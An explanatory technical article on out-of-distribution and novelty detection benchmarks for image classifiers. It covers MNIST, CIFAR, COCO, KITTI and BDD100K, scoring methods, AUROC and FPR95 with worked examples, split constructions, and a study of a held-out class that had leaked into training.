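# Benchmark datasets for out-of-distribution and novelty detection: MNIST, CIFAR, COCO, KITTI and BDD100K

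## What an out-of-distribution benchmark consists of

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that lie outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. The data and classes it did learn to handle are its in-distribution (ID) data. The task exists because an image classifier has one output for each class it learned and none for "something else". A classifier of handwritten digits has ten outputs and returns the digit with the largest one, even when the input is a photograph of a shoe.

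The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes two situations in which a model needs to recognize unfamiliar inputs. A food classifier should reject users' selfies instead of classifying them as a dish. A driving system should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets an object that was not in its training data. Ordinary testing is a poor measure of either ability because the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. The builders of an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark instead take a known dataset, add images that they declare unknown, and measure how well a detector tells the two groups apart.

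### The parts of a benchmark

Every out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark needs in-distribution (ID) training and test sets, OOD test data, an OOD score and a metric. The model trains on the ID training images. At test time it receives new images of the known classes mixed with OOD images, and the detector gives each image an OOD score. Here, a higher score means that the image looks more ID. The detector accepts images that score above a threshold and rejects the rest. The metric summarizes all the scores in one number.

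An image is OOD only relative to a particular ID dataset. A small photograph of a dog is ID for a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has a dog class, but OOD for a model trained on the digits of MNIST.

A careful benchmark also has validation data for choosing the settings that most detectors need. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the second version of a shared codebase for comparing detectors, that earlier papers often chose these settings by trying several values on the OOD test images and keeping the best, which made their results overoptimistic. Their own protocol sets aside separate OOD validation images, whose classes do not occur among the OOD test images. They impose a similar rule on methods that use some OOD images during training, since a detector trained on the same classes it will later have to reject faces a much easier test.

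The same researchers charted the datasets used in more than 100 recent papers and found that the papers did not consistently use the same pairs. So two detectors with published scores of, say, 0.93 and 0.95 may never have been tested on the same images.

### Two ways to compute a score

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the paper from which research under the name "OOD detection" largely descends. The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K numbers, the logits z_1, …, z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

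p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The score of an image x is the largest of these:

s(x) = max over k of p_k(x)

If there are three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the score is 0.67. Raising the first logit to 4 increases the score to 0.94. The exponential function makes it easy for a network to produce high scores, and Hendrycks and Gimpel blame it for much of the overconfidence they observed. When they fed random noise to an MNIST classifier, the top probability averaged 91%, compared with 86% on real digits that the classifier got wrong.

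The score is still useful for detection. Most real digits received an even higher top probability than the noise did, so the score ranked a digit above a noise image about 90% of the time. A detector only needs to rank the images correctly, so it can work even though a score of 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance of being correct here.

A different family of scores measures distance to the training data. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this, so these methods use features, the numbers that a network computes internally, usually just before its last layer. Write f(x) for the features of an image. One version, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) include in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the codebase, finds the centre of each training class in feature space and takes the distance to the nearest centre:

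s(x) = − min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the training features spread. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides by this spread, so a deviation counts for less in directions where ID images vary a lot. The minus sign keeps scores high for ID images. Another version uses the distance to the nearest stored training images instead of the distance to the class averages.

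Softmax and distance scores can disagree. The softmax compares the classes only with one another, so an image can get a score near 1 because "truck" beats every other class by a wide margin, even if the image's features are far from those of any truck in the training set. A distance score would flag that image, but it would miss an out-of-distribution image whose features happen to be close to those of the training trucks.

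Both are post-hoc detectors, which work on a trained model without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that this matters in practice because retraining a deployed model can cost too much.

### AUROC and FPR95

The standard metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

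FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. A lower value is better.

If four ID images have scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four OOD images have scores 0.75, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, there are 4 × 4 = 16 ID–OOD pairs. The ID images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all four OOD images, which accounts for 8 pairs. Those at 0.7 and 0.6 each score higher than every OOD image except the one at 0.75, which adds 6. The ID image therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, and the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875.

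Accepting at least 95% of the four ID images means accepting all four, so the threshold must be 0.6. One of the four OOD images, with a score of 0.75, is also accepted, so the FPR95 is 1/4, or 25%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel call an AUROC of 0.8 to 0.9 "good" on a rough scale that they describe as debatable. By that scale, a good detector may accept one unknown image in four. Detectors with the same AUROC can also have very different FPR95s. If the highest OOD score rises from 0.75 to 0.95, that image scores above every ID image, and the AUROC falls to 12/16 = 0.75 while the FPR95 stays at 25%. If that OOD score stays at 0.75 and the lowest ID score falls from 0.6 to 0.35 instead, the AUROC is again 0.75, but the threshold must drop to 0.35 to keep that ID image. Three of the four OOD images then pass, so the FPR95 is 75%. A few low-scoring ID images can therefore greatly raise the FPR95 of a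 detector whose AUROC looks respectable.

Neither the AUROC nor the FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. If the example had 40 OOD images instead of four, with the same mix of scores, both metrics would stay the same, even though the detector would accept ten OOD images and only four ID images at the threshold of 0.6. For this reason Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which depends on the proportions of ID and OOD images. A random detector's AUPR also changes with them, so AUPR values are hard to compare across benchmarks.

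Some papers reverse the sign convention. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) negates the maximum softmax probability and flags an image when the result exceeds a threshold, so a high value means OOD. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, whereas the first version of OpenOOD treats ID inputs as positive. Reversing both the score and the labels leaves the AUROC unchanged, because an ID score S exceeds an OOD score E exactly when −E exceeds −S. Reversing only one of them changes the example's AUROC from 0.875 to 0.125.

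The false positive rate, by contrast, depends on how a paper sets the threshold. Suppose a paper sets it so that the detector *catches* 95% of the OOD images, and then counts the ID images that it wrongly rejects. In the example, the detector must reject everything up to 0.75, including the ID images at 0.7 and 0.6. The false positive rate becomes 50% instead of 25%, although the detector and its scores are the same. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers set the threshold the same way.

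### What changes between ID and OOD images

Researchers distinguish two ways in which images can differ from the training data. In a semantic shift, the image shows a class that is not among the training classes. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different, for example because of a change in style, weather, camera or resolution. For a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a photograph of a giraffe is a semantic shift and a pencil sketch of a cat is a covariate shift.

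In the notation of the survey by Yang and colleagues, X is the image, Y is its label, and the data follow a joint distribution P(X, Y). Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y). Semantic shift changes P(Y) because new labels appear, and it also changes P(X) because images of the new classes look different. A detector can react to this change in appearance without using any information about the class, which is why some popular pairs of datasets are separable for trivial reasons.

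MNIST was built from data with a covariate shift. NIST, the US standards institute, originally took its training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high-school students. The classes were the same ten digits, but the employees wrote much more cleanly. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain on the dataset's page, *The MNIST Database*, that they mixed the two sources so that results would not depend on which one was used for testing.

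In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained an object detector (a model that draws a box around each object and names it) on 30,000 daytime driving images. Its average precision, a measure of how accurately it finds and names objects, was 30.6 on daytime images and 23.6 on non-daytime images, which were mostly taken at night. A detector trained on 30,000 non-daytime images scored 25.3 on the same non-daytime test images, closing only 1.7 points of the 7-point gap. The remaining gap suggests that night images are harder even for a detector trained on them.

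An OOD detector usually shouldn't reject a pencil sketch of a cat or a street at night, because an ordinary classifier is supposed to cope with a change of style. Yang and colleagues define the task, in one formulation, as detecting inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They allow exceptions in medical imaging, where caution may justify rejecting anything that departs from the training data at all. Most benchmarks leave out covariate-shifted ID images like the sketch and the night street, so they don't test whether a detector accepts them. Zhang and colleagues include them as ID images that the detector should accept, and call this the full-spectrum setting. Nearly all the methods they tried did markedly worse in this setting, so many detectors that look good at finding new classes are partly responding to new appearances.

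Benchmarks also divide OOD images into near-OOD images, which resemble the ID data in content and style, and far-OOD images, which plainly differ from it. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a small colour photograph of a wolf is near-OOD and a handwritten 7 is far-OOD. *OpenOOD* defines near-OOD datasets as those with only a semantic shift from the ID data, and far-OOD datasets as those that also have an obvious covariate shift.

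In practice, the distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD is less clear. OpenOOD classes FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, as near-OOD for MNIST because the backgrounds look alike, though clothing has little in common with digits. It classes the same pictures as far-OOD for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues say that they group datasets either by the meaning of the images or by how hard they prove empirically. Where difficulty decides the grouping, near-OOD is unsurprisingly harder. Grading by meaning alone is more principled. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes one attempt to do this, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, whose easy and hard test sets differ in how similar the unknown classes are to the training classes.

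### Several names for neighbouring tasks

Research on unknown inputs goes by several names, and the differences lie in what the model knows from training and what it must output.

In novelty detection, the training data contain one or more classes, and the detector decides whether an input belongs to any of them, without having to identify which. The case with a single training class is the one-class protocol, for example training on the digit 3 and treating the other nine digits as novel. The motive differs a little from fault-finding, since researchers in this tradition often want to keep the novel examples and learn from them later.

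In open-set recognition, the model must also classify: it trains on several labelled classes and outputs either the correct class or "unknown" for each input. A model that rejects every unknown input but confuses 4 with 9 fails half of the task. As Yang and colleagues define it, OOD detection for classifiers likewise requires the model to classify ID inputs accurately and reject the rest. The two fields differ mainly in convention. Open-set researchers discourage training on extra data because their theory of risk assumes that none is used, while many OOD detection methods train on outside images. OOD detection also covers models with other outputs, such as several labels per image.

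The same papers also use the terms anomaly detection and outlier detection. Anomaly detection includes departures that involve no new class, such as a scratch on a factory part. Outlier detection has no separate training phase, because the algorithm receives the whole dataset at once and picks out the examples that do not fit. Later surveys, including *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), keep the same five-way division.

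Zhang and colleagues consider much of this vocabulary a nuisance. They argue that open-set recognition and OOD detection have the same goal, and that the separate names have led two groups of researchers to develop methods on separate benchmarks. Still, readers can often tell from the name of the task how the split was built.

### Three ways to build a split

OOD detection traditionally uses a cross-dataset pair, in which one whole dataset is ID and another is OOD. For example, a model might train on all of CIFAR-10 and then be shown images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This takes little work and keeps the training set intact, so the classifier is a standard one whose accuracy other people can check. However, the two datasets differ in far more than their classes, and the second may also contain ID classes, which the benchmark's builders then have to find and remove.

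Researchers in open-set recognition prefer the class hold-out split, in which some classes of one dataset are ID and the rest are OOD. A common version trains on six of the MNIST digits and tests on all ten. The images share one origin and one format, so the shift is almost purely semantic, and a detector cannot do well just by recognising a different camera. However, the problem is smaller, and a classifier for only six digits has little practical use. *OpenOOD* also notes that the resulting classifiers no longer match the standard ones. Results depend on which classes are held out, so *OpenOOD* averages its MNIST figures over five splits.

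Both constructions assume that a whole image is either ID or OOD, but a street scene or household photograph can contain both a known dog and an unknown machine. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) report in *Microsoft COCO* that their images contain 7.7 labelled objects from 3.5 categories on average, and that only 10% show a single category. The remaining way to build a split therefore uses unknown objects within scenes. An object detector trains on a list of known classes, and each box it draws gets its own OOD score. The builders either collect images without any known objects, so that every confident box is an error, or mark each unknown object. In both cases, objects that the detector fails to box get no score, a problem that classifiers do not have.

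### The datasets

Nobody created any of the datasets in the table to test OOD detection. Researchers borrowed them because they were free, familiar and already labelled.

| Dataset | Year | Images | Classes | Original purpose | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 60,000 training and 10,000 test; 28 × 28 pixels, grey | 10 digits | Trying out pattern recognition on real data | Both |
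| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test; 32 × 32 pixels, colour | 10 | Classifying objects in tiny photographs | Both |
| CIFAR-100 | 2009 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test; 32 × 32 pixels, colour | 100, in 20 superclasses | The same, with finer classes | Both |
| KITTI | 2012 | 7,481 training and 7,518 test (object detection); frames from a camera on a car | 8 object labels | Stereo vision, motion estimation and object detection for driving | Mostly ID |
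| COCO | 2014 | 328,000; typically 640 × 480 pixels, colour | 80 released, 91 planned | Finding and outlining objects in everyday scenes | Both |
| BDD100K | 2018 | 70,000 training, 10,000 validation and 20,000 test; 720p video frames | 10 box classes | Training one driving model for many tasks | Mostly ID |

The figures for CIFAR come from Krizhevsky's web page. He made both datasets with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton by labelling part of a collection of 80 million tiny images. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class and CIFAR-100 has 600, so a model has a tenth as many examples of each class to learn from in CIFAR-100.

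*Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012) introduced the KITTI dataset, and the benchmark's page, *Object Detection Evaluation*, gives the image counts. Geiger's slides, *The KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite* (2012), list eight labels: car, van, truck, pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist, tram and "misc". BDD100K is far larger, with 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each from tens of thousands of drivers in the United States. Its image tasks use only the frame at the tenth second of each video.

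Both 80 and 91 appear in the literature as the number of classes in COCO. Lin and colleagues chose 91 categories but released outlines for only 80 in 2014, and COCO's website still lists 80. The eleven they left out include hats, shoes and eyeglasses, which were too numerous, and doors and windows, which were too ambiguous to label well. These objects are still in the photographs, so a detector trained on COCO's 80 categories has been trained on thousands of shoes as unlabelled background. (The image size in the table is from a University of Central Florida page, UCF's *COCO*.)

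## MNIST and splits made by holding out classes

### What MNIST can test

Every MNIST image shows a single light digit, scaled to a common size and centred on a black background. The images have no scenery or colour, so apart from the slant and thickness of the strokes, they differ mainly in shape. Researchers can therefore use MNIST to test quickly, and with little computation, whether a detector can tell unfamiliar shapes from familiar ones, but not whether it copes with a new background.

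Researchers usually pair MNIST with one of four other datasets. notMNIST contains characters in printed typefaces. Fashion-MNIST has the same number of images as MNIST, in the same small greyscale format, but shows ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, according to *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (2021). The fourth is CIFAR-10, whose photographs researchers shrink and convert to greyscale to match MNIST.

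Hendrycks and Gimpel tested three of these partners in 2016, using the maximum softmax probability as a baseline score. Their classifier, a network with three layers of 256 neurons, misclassified 1.69% of the test digits. A year later, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and compared this baseline with a new method, ODIN. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and slightly alters each image in the direction that raises its top probability. The table gives the AUROCs.

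| OOD partner of MNIST | Softmax baseline, 2016 | Same baseline, 2017 | ODIN, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 0.96 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| notMNIST | 0.85 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| Grey CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The hardest dataset to distinguish from MNIST was notMNIST, even though Omniglot's characters, like MNIST's digits, are handwritten. The difficulty of a pair is hard to guess by looking at it. Repeating the baseline raised its AUROC on notMNIST by 12 points (second column), while ODIN added one more. The 2016 figures are historically important, but beating them is weak evidence that a new method is good.

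More recently, Yang and colleagues ran dozens of methods on LeNet, a small convolutional network, for the first version of OpenOOD. For MNIST, their near-OOD score is an average over notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and their far-OOD score is an average over CIFAR-10 and three other sets of textures, objects and scenes. The maximum softmax probability scored 0.915 on near-OOD and 0.985 on far-OOD, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.980 and 0.981. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so a difference of 0.01 means little, and they consider gains from 99.2% to 99.4% worthless. A high far-OOD score is also a poor guide to near-OOD performance. One method, which compares correlations between internal features, scored 0.998 on far-OOD and 0.739 on near-OOD.

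MNIST now also serves as a far-OOD dataset for models trained on CIFAR. But MNIST digits can be hard to detect as OOD, since some generative models trained on Fashion-MNIST assign them higher likelihoods than they assign to their own training images.

### Training on a single digit

Known and unknown images are harder to tell apart when they come from the same dataset. The most extreme way to split a dataset into known and unknown classes is the one-class protocol. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) used it to test the Deep SVDD method in *Deep One-Class Classification*.

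If the digit 3 is the known class, the detector trains only on the roughly 6,000 training images of 3s. It then scores all 10,000 test images, of which about 1,000 are 3s and 9,000 are other digits, and the researchers compute the AUROC. They repeat this for each of the other digits, training a new detector every time, and average the ten AUROCs. Ruff and colleagues also repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, so their MNIST result for one method comes from 100 training runs.

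The softmax score is useless here. With only one class it equals exp(z)/exp(z) = 1 for every image. Deep SVDD instead trains a network φ with weights W to map all the training images x_1, …, x_n close to a fixed point c:

minimize over W: (1/n) Σ_i ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖²

The first term is the average squared distance from c. The second keeps the weights of each layer l small, with λ setting how strongly. With the sign chosen so that a higher score means more ID, the OOD score is

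s(x) = −‖φ(x; W) − c‖²

The idea is that the network can map very different 3s to the same place only by extracting the features they share. An 8 lacks some of those features, so it should land farther away. The objective doesn't guarantee this, because the network never trains on an 8.

A network that outputs c for every image also makes the first term zero, but it detects nothing. Ruff and colleagues prove that this "hypersphere collapse" is easy if the layers have bias terms, which are constants added to their outputs, because the constants alone can produce c when the weights are zero. They therefore remove the bias terms, avoid activation functions with a nonzero upper or lower bound, and fix c before training as the average output of the initial network.

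They compared Deep SVDD with three older methods that work on compressed pixels. Kernel density estimation measures how densely the training images surround a test image. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary around most of the training images. An isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate an image from the rest, on the theory that odd images need fewer. These are the average AUROCs, calculated from the per-class results of Ruff and colleagues:

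| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | 0.869 | 0.649 |
| One-class SVM | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| Isolation forest | 0.923 | 0.555 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 |

Deep SVDD clearly outperformed the other methods on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its average score was no better than that of kernel density estimation, a method from 1962. Its best score there was 0.759, with ships as the known class. With birds as the known class it scored 0.508, which is close to chance.

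MNIST averages have risen slightly since. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) reports an average AUROC of 0.955. Its detector also has a guaranteed AUROC when an adversary slightly alters the images. That guarantee was only 0.575 for the largest alterations considered, of size 72/255, so "nearly solved" applies only to unaltered digits.

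The averaging can also hide a failure. The AUROC against several unknown classes is the average of the AUROCs against each class, weighted by the number of images in it. Suppose a detector trained on 4s scores 0.99 against eight of the other digits but only 0.60 against 9s. Its reported AUROC is (8 × 0.99 + 0.60)/9 ≈ 0.95, which looks excellent even though the detector can barely tell a 9 from a 4.

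Detecting OOD digits gets harder again when there are several known classes without labels. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trained autoencoders on the digits 4, 5 and 7 together. An autoencoder compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and a large reconstruction error marks the image as OOD. The autoencoders reconstructed the digit 8 badly, as intended, but they reconstructed the digit 1 well, because a network that can reconstruct 4s, 5s and 7s can also reconstruct a 1. Their reproduction of an earlier autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.866, and their best version reached 0.929, which is good but lower than Deep SVDD's average for single digits eight years earlier.

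### Why CIFAR-10 was harder

Two handwritten 3s overlap in many of their pixels, but two photographs of birds may have almost no pixels in common if one bird is a speck against the sky and the other fills the frame among leaves. The first photograph may look more like one of an airplane. The pixel distance between two CIFAR-10 images therefore depends more on their background, colour and layout than on their class.

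Ruff and colleagues found that kernel density estimation did best on classes whose images share an overall layout or colour. Truck images mostly divide into a street below and sky above, and images of deer or frogs tend to have similar colours overall. A detector can score well above chance on such classes without recognizing a truck or a frog. Similar cues can also mislead a detector. Their isolation forest, trained on frogs, had an AUROC of 0.429, which means that a random image of something else was more likely than not to be rated more typical of the frog class than a random frog.

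A network trained from scratch on 5,000 birds is unlikely to do better, because it never sees anything else and so makes no errors from which it could learn which features matter. Self-supervised training gives it artificial tasks that produce such errors. One task is to predict how far an image has been rotated, which is easier for a network that has learned which way up a car goes. Another is to recognize two altered copies of the same photograph. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) trained networks on such tasks and then applied a simple one-class method to their features. The best combination averaged 0.925 on one-class CIFAR-10, with 0.989 for automobiles and 0.831 for cats. Most of CIFAR-10's difficulty had been in the features, and better scoring rules applied to the old features could not have closed a gap of that size.

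The one-class protocol is still in use. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin $\ell_p$-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies it to Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yamaç and colleagues report 0.717 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.696 for the best earlier method in their comparison. Their training pulls the reconstruction of a disturbed image towards the clean original and pushes it away from the disturbed copy. The result is progress for autoencoders but is far below the 0.925 from 2020, and the researchers acknowledge that their method trails those based on image transformations on several CIFAR-100 classes. They also used a validation set containing some anomalies to choose which version of each trained network to keep. This is a fair way to compare methods if all of them do it, but it is impossible for someone who has no examples of the unknown.

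Labels help a lot when there is more than one known class. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives each known class its own sphere and trains the spheres to stay apart. With airplanes and frogs as the known classes of CIFAR-10, it scored 0.901, compared with 0.465 for Deep SVDD. On MNIST, with the digits 0 and 2 as the known classes, it scored 0.968 and a rival method scored 0.976. These figures average a one-against-the-rest AUROC for each known class, so they may partly reflect how well the network tells airplanes from frogs, which it had labels for. They are not directly comparable with the single-class averages.

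### Nine known classes and one unknown

The reverse design treats nine classes as normal and the remaining one as novel. This is closer to how people imagine a deployed detector, which is trained on many kinds of things and then shown a new one. It also removes the averaging problem, because each test has only one unknown class. But nine classes of photographs, pooled without labels, vary so much that the tenth may fall within their range.

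Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, measure this overlap with what they call neighbourhood class leakage. They take a labelled set of m images that includes all the classes, and a representation such as raw pixels. For each image i they find the k nearest other images, N_k(i), and compute the share whose label differs from y_i, the label of image i:

ℓ_k(i) = (1/k) Σ over j in N_k(i) of 1[y_j ≠ y_i]

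The term 1[y_j ≠ y_i] is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. If a cat's five nearest neighbours are two cats, a dog, a deer and a frog, its leakage is 3/5 = 0.6. The leakage of the dataset is the average over all its images:

L_k = (1/m) Σ_i ℓ_k(i)

A value of 0 means that all of every image's neighbours belong to its own class. If position were unrelated to class, ten equally large classes would give about 0.9, since nine out of ten neighbours would belong to another class.

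Ascárate and colleagues then held out each class in turn and ran three standard detectors: nearest-neighbour distance, isolation forest and local outlier factor, which compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours. They ran each detector on raw pixels and on the internal codes of an autoencoder trained only on the nine normal classes. The table below includes Imagenette, a set of ten classes of larger photographs. The inversion rate is the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 0.5, averaged over the three detectors.

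| Dataset and features | Leakage | Inversion rate | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, autoencoder | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Imagenette, autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Each row covers three detectors and ten held-out classes, giving 30 results. One of the 30 was below chance on Fashion-MNIST pixels, and 13 were on CIFAR-10 pixels. In those 13 cases, the detector rated the supposedly novel images as more normal than the normal ones. One would expect this if the held-out class sits in a crowded region of feature space while many normal images lie at the edges. A detector that measures distance or density would then be working as designed, even though it scores below chance on the benchmark.

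Reversing a detector's score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, but the reversal has to apply to every unknown class. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.3 when frogs are held out and 0.7 when automobiles are. Reversing its score raises the AUROC for frogs to 0.7 but lowers it for automobiles to 0.3. Choosing the right direction for each class would require knowing in advance which class will appear, and novelty detection is meant to work without that knowledge.

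The last column of the table measures this. Ascárate and colleagues set aside results within 0.05 of chance, count how many held-out classes clearly favour each direction, and subtract the larger share from 1. A value of 0.50 for CIFAR-10 means that even the better direction clearly works for only half of the classes.

They also reject the reply that a stronger detector would solve the problem. In their view, a method could raise every AUROC above 0.5 by exploiting quirks in how one dataset's classes are arranged, without learning any general notion of what is unusual. They tested no stronger detector, so this is an argument rather than a finding. The work is a short preprint with three simple scorers and two kinds of low-level features. The leakage index also explains less than the headline suggests. It separates Fashion-MNIST from the two sets of photographs, but within Fashion-MNIST the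 inversion rate rose from 0.03 to 0.23 while leakage barely changed.

Better features seem to remove most of the overlap. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) computed the same index on 52 test settings built from networks fine-tuned with labels on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and found an average leakage of about 0.09. That average makes the features look better than they are, because the networks had already learned to separate many of the classes treated as unknown. Still, it suggests that the inversions are due more to unlabelled pixels and autoencoder codes than to CIFAR-10 itself. Anyone who reports a nine-against-one result should say which features the detector used.

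### Open-set splits

Open-set recognition keeps the class labels of the known images, so the network has a reason to learn what separates a cat from a truck. OpenOOD has a six-against-four split of MNIST, a similar one of CIFAR-10, and a split of CIFAR-100 into 50 known and 50 unknown classes. Yang and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Method | MNIST, 6 known and 4 unknown | CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 unknown | CIFAR-100, 50 known and 50 unknown |
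|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.962 | 0.853 | 0.810 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.975 | 0.869 | 0.834 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.429 | 0.551 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.558 | 0.484 | 0.464 |

The plain softmax score does quite well on all three. On CIFAR-10 it beats Deep SVDD by a wide margin, but the comparison is uneven because Deep SVDD ignores the labels and treats the six known classes as one. The Mahalanobis score falls below chance on CIFAR-10 even though it uses features from a classifier trained with labels. The nearest-neighbour score also measures distance in feature space but is the best of the four, so the choice of score can matter as much as the features.

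With MNIST as the known dataset, the Mahalanobis score was among the best methods at detecting notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but it would have been the wrong choice for held-out CIFAR-10 classes. Yang and colleagues find that methods that do well on open-set splits usually do well on near-OOD pairs too, but their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results show that this agreement does not hold across different known datasets.

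In two other common splits, CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the classifier trains on four classes of CIFAR-10, and the unknown images come from 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100 that do not overlap with those four. This provides more unknown classes than the six left over in CIFAR-10. The change in appearance between the datasets is small because both come from the same collection of tiny photographs.

The difficulty of a split depends on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones, not on how many unknown classes there are. For example, telling trucks from buses is harder than telling trucks from orchids. AUROC and FPR95 both average over the unknown classes, and the FPR95 threshold depends only on the ID images. If a set of 10 unknown classes and a set of 50 were both drawn at random from the same pool, their expected scores would therefore be equal. Using more classes mainly makes the result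 less dependent on which ones were chosen.

### A trained class relabelled as unknown

An AUROC below chance can also come from a mistake in building the split. Balachandran, an independent researcher, found one while testing a detector on the Tobacco benchmark, a collection of scanned documents. Memos were supposed to be the unknown class, and the detector's AUROC was 0.326. But the network had trained on memos, and they were also in the fit set, the ID examples from which the detector estimates what normal documents look like. The detector correctly scored memos as familiar, but the benchmark treated those scores as wrong because it labeled memos as unknown.

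Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network five times with different random seeds. The average AUROC for the same class rose to 0.911. In a second check, Balachandran kept the original network and replaced the memos with advertisements, a class the network had never trained on, and the AUROC was 0.936. Balachandran also trained 15 more document models and 15 text models, leaving out one class each time. The drastic inversion did not return, although one newsgroup on Macintosh hardware remained close to chance.

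With any class hold-out split, it is easy to mistakenly test a network that was trained on the held-out class. For example, someone might download a classifier trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and treat cats as the unknown class, even though the training set included 5,000 cat images.

Retraining a network for every suspicious class is expensive, so Balachandran proposes a cheaper test, the leak fingerprint. It compares two numbers, both computed from features that the network has already produced:

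1. The AUROC of a simple linear classifier that trains on labelled examples of both the known classes and the supposedly unknown one, and then has to separate new examples.
2. The best AUROC of two ordinary detectors, Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance, which see only the ID data.

The test reports a leak if the first number is at least 0.95 and the second is below 0.65. A network trained on memos has learned to separate them from letters and forms, so a linear classifier with labels identifies them easily. The ordinary detectors score them as familiar because memos are in the fit set. When a class is new but hard to recognize, the classifier with labels tends to do worse too. For the newsgroup on Macintosh hardware, for instance, ordinary detectors had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60, and the classifier with labels reached only 0.882.

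Balachandran tested the fingerprint on images with four networks, two trained on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. The fingerprint detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean settings. Both misses involved CIFAR-10's cat class, which the ordinary detectors scored as somewhat unusual even when cats were in the fit set. The false alarm came from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, a pair that is hard even without a leak. It was the only alarm across 24 standard cross-dataset pairs, which makes sense because using a separate dataset as OOD does not put a trained class into the fit set.

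The most convincing result uses no fixed thresholds. For each of the 20 leaks, Balachandran removed the suspect class from the fit set and changed nothing else. The better of the two ordinary detectors then scored between 0.81 and 1.00, up from between 0.25 and 0.78. This isolates the effect of the fit set, but it does not show that the detectors can find new classes, because the networks had still trained on the removed classes.

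The leakage index of Ascárate and colleagues could not detect this mistake. On Balachandran's 52 settings, it separated leaked from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.52, while a score based on the fingerprint reached 0.995. The index detects overlapping classes, but the leaked classes formed separate, tidy clusters, so their neighbours mostly had the right label. The fingerprint detects a class that was already given to the detector as normal.

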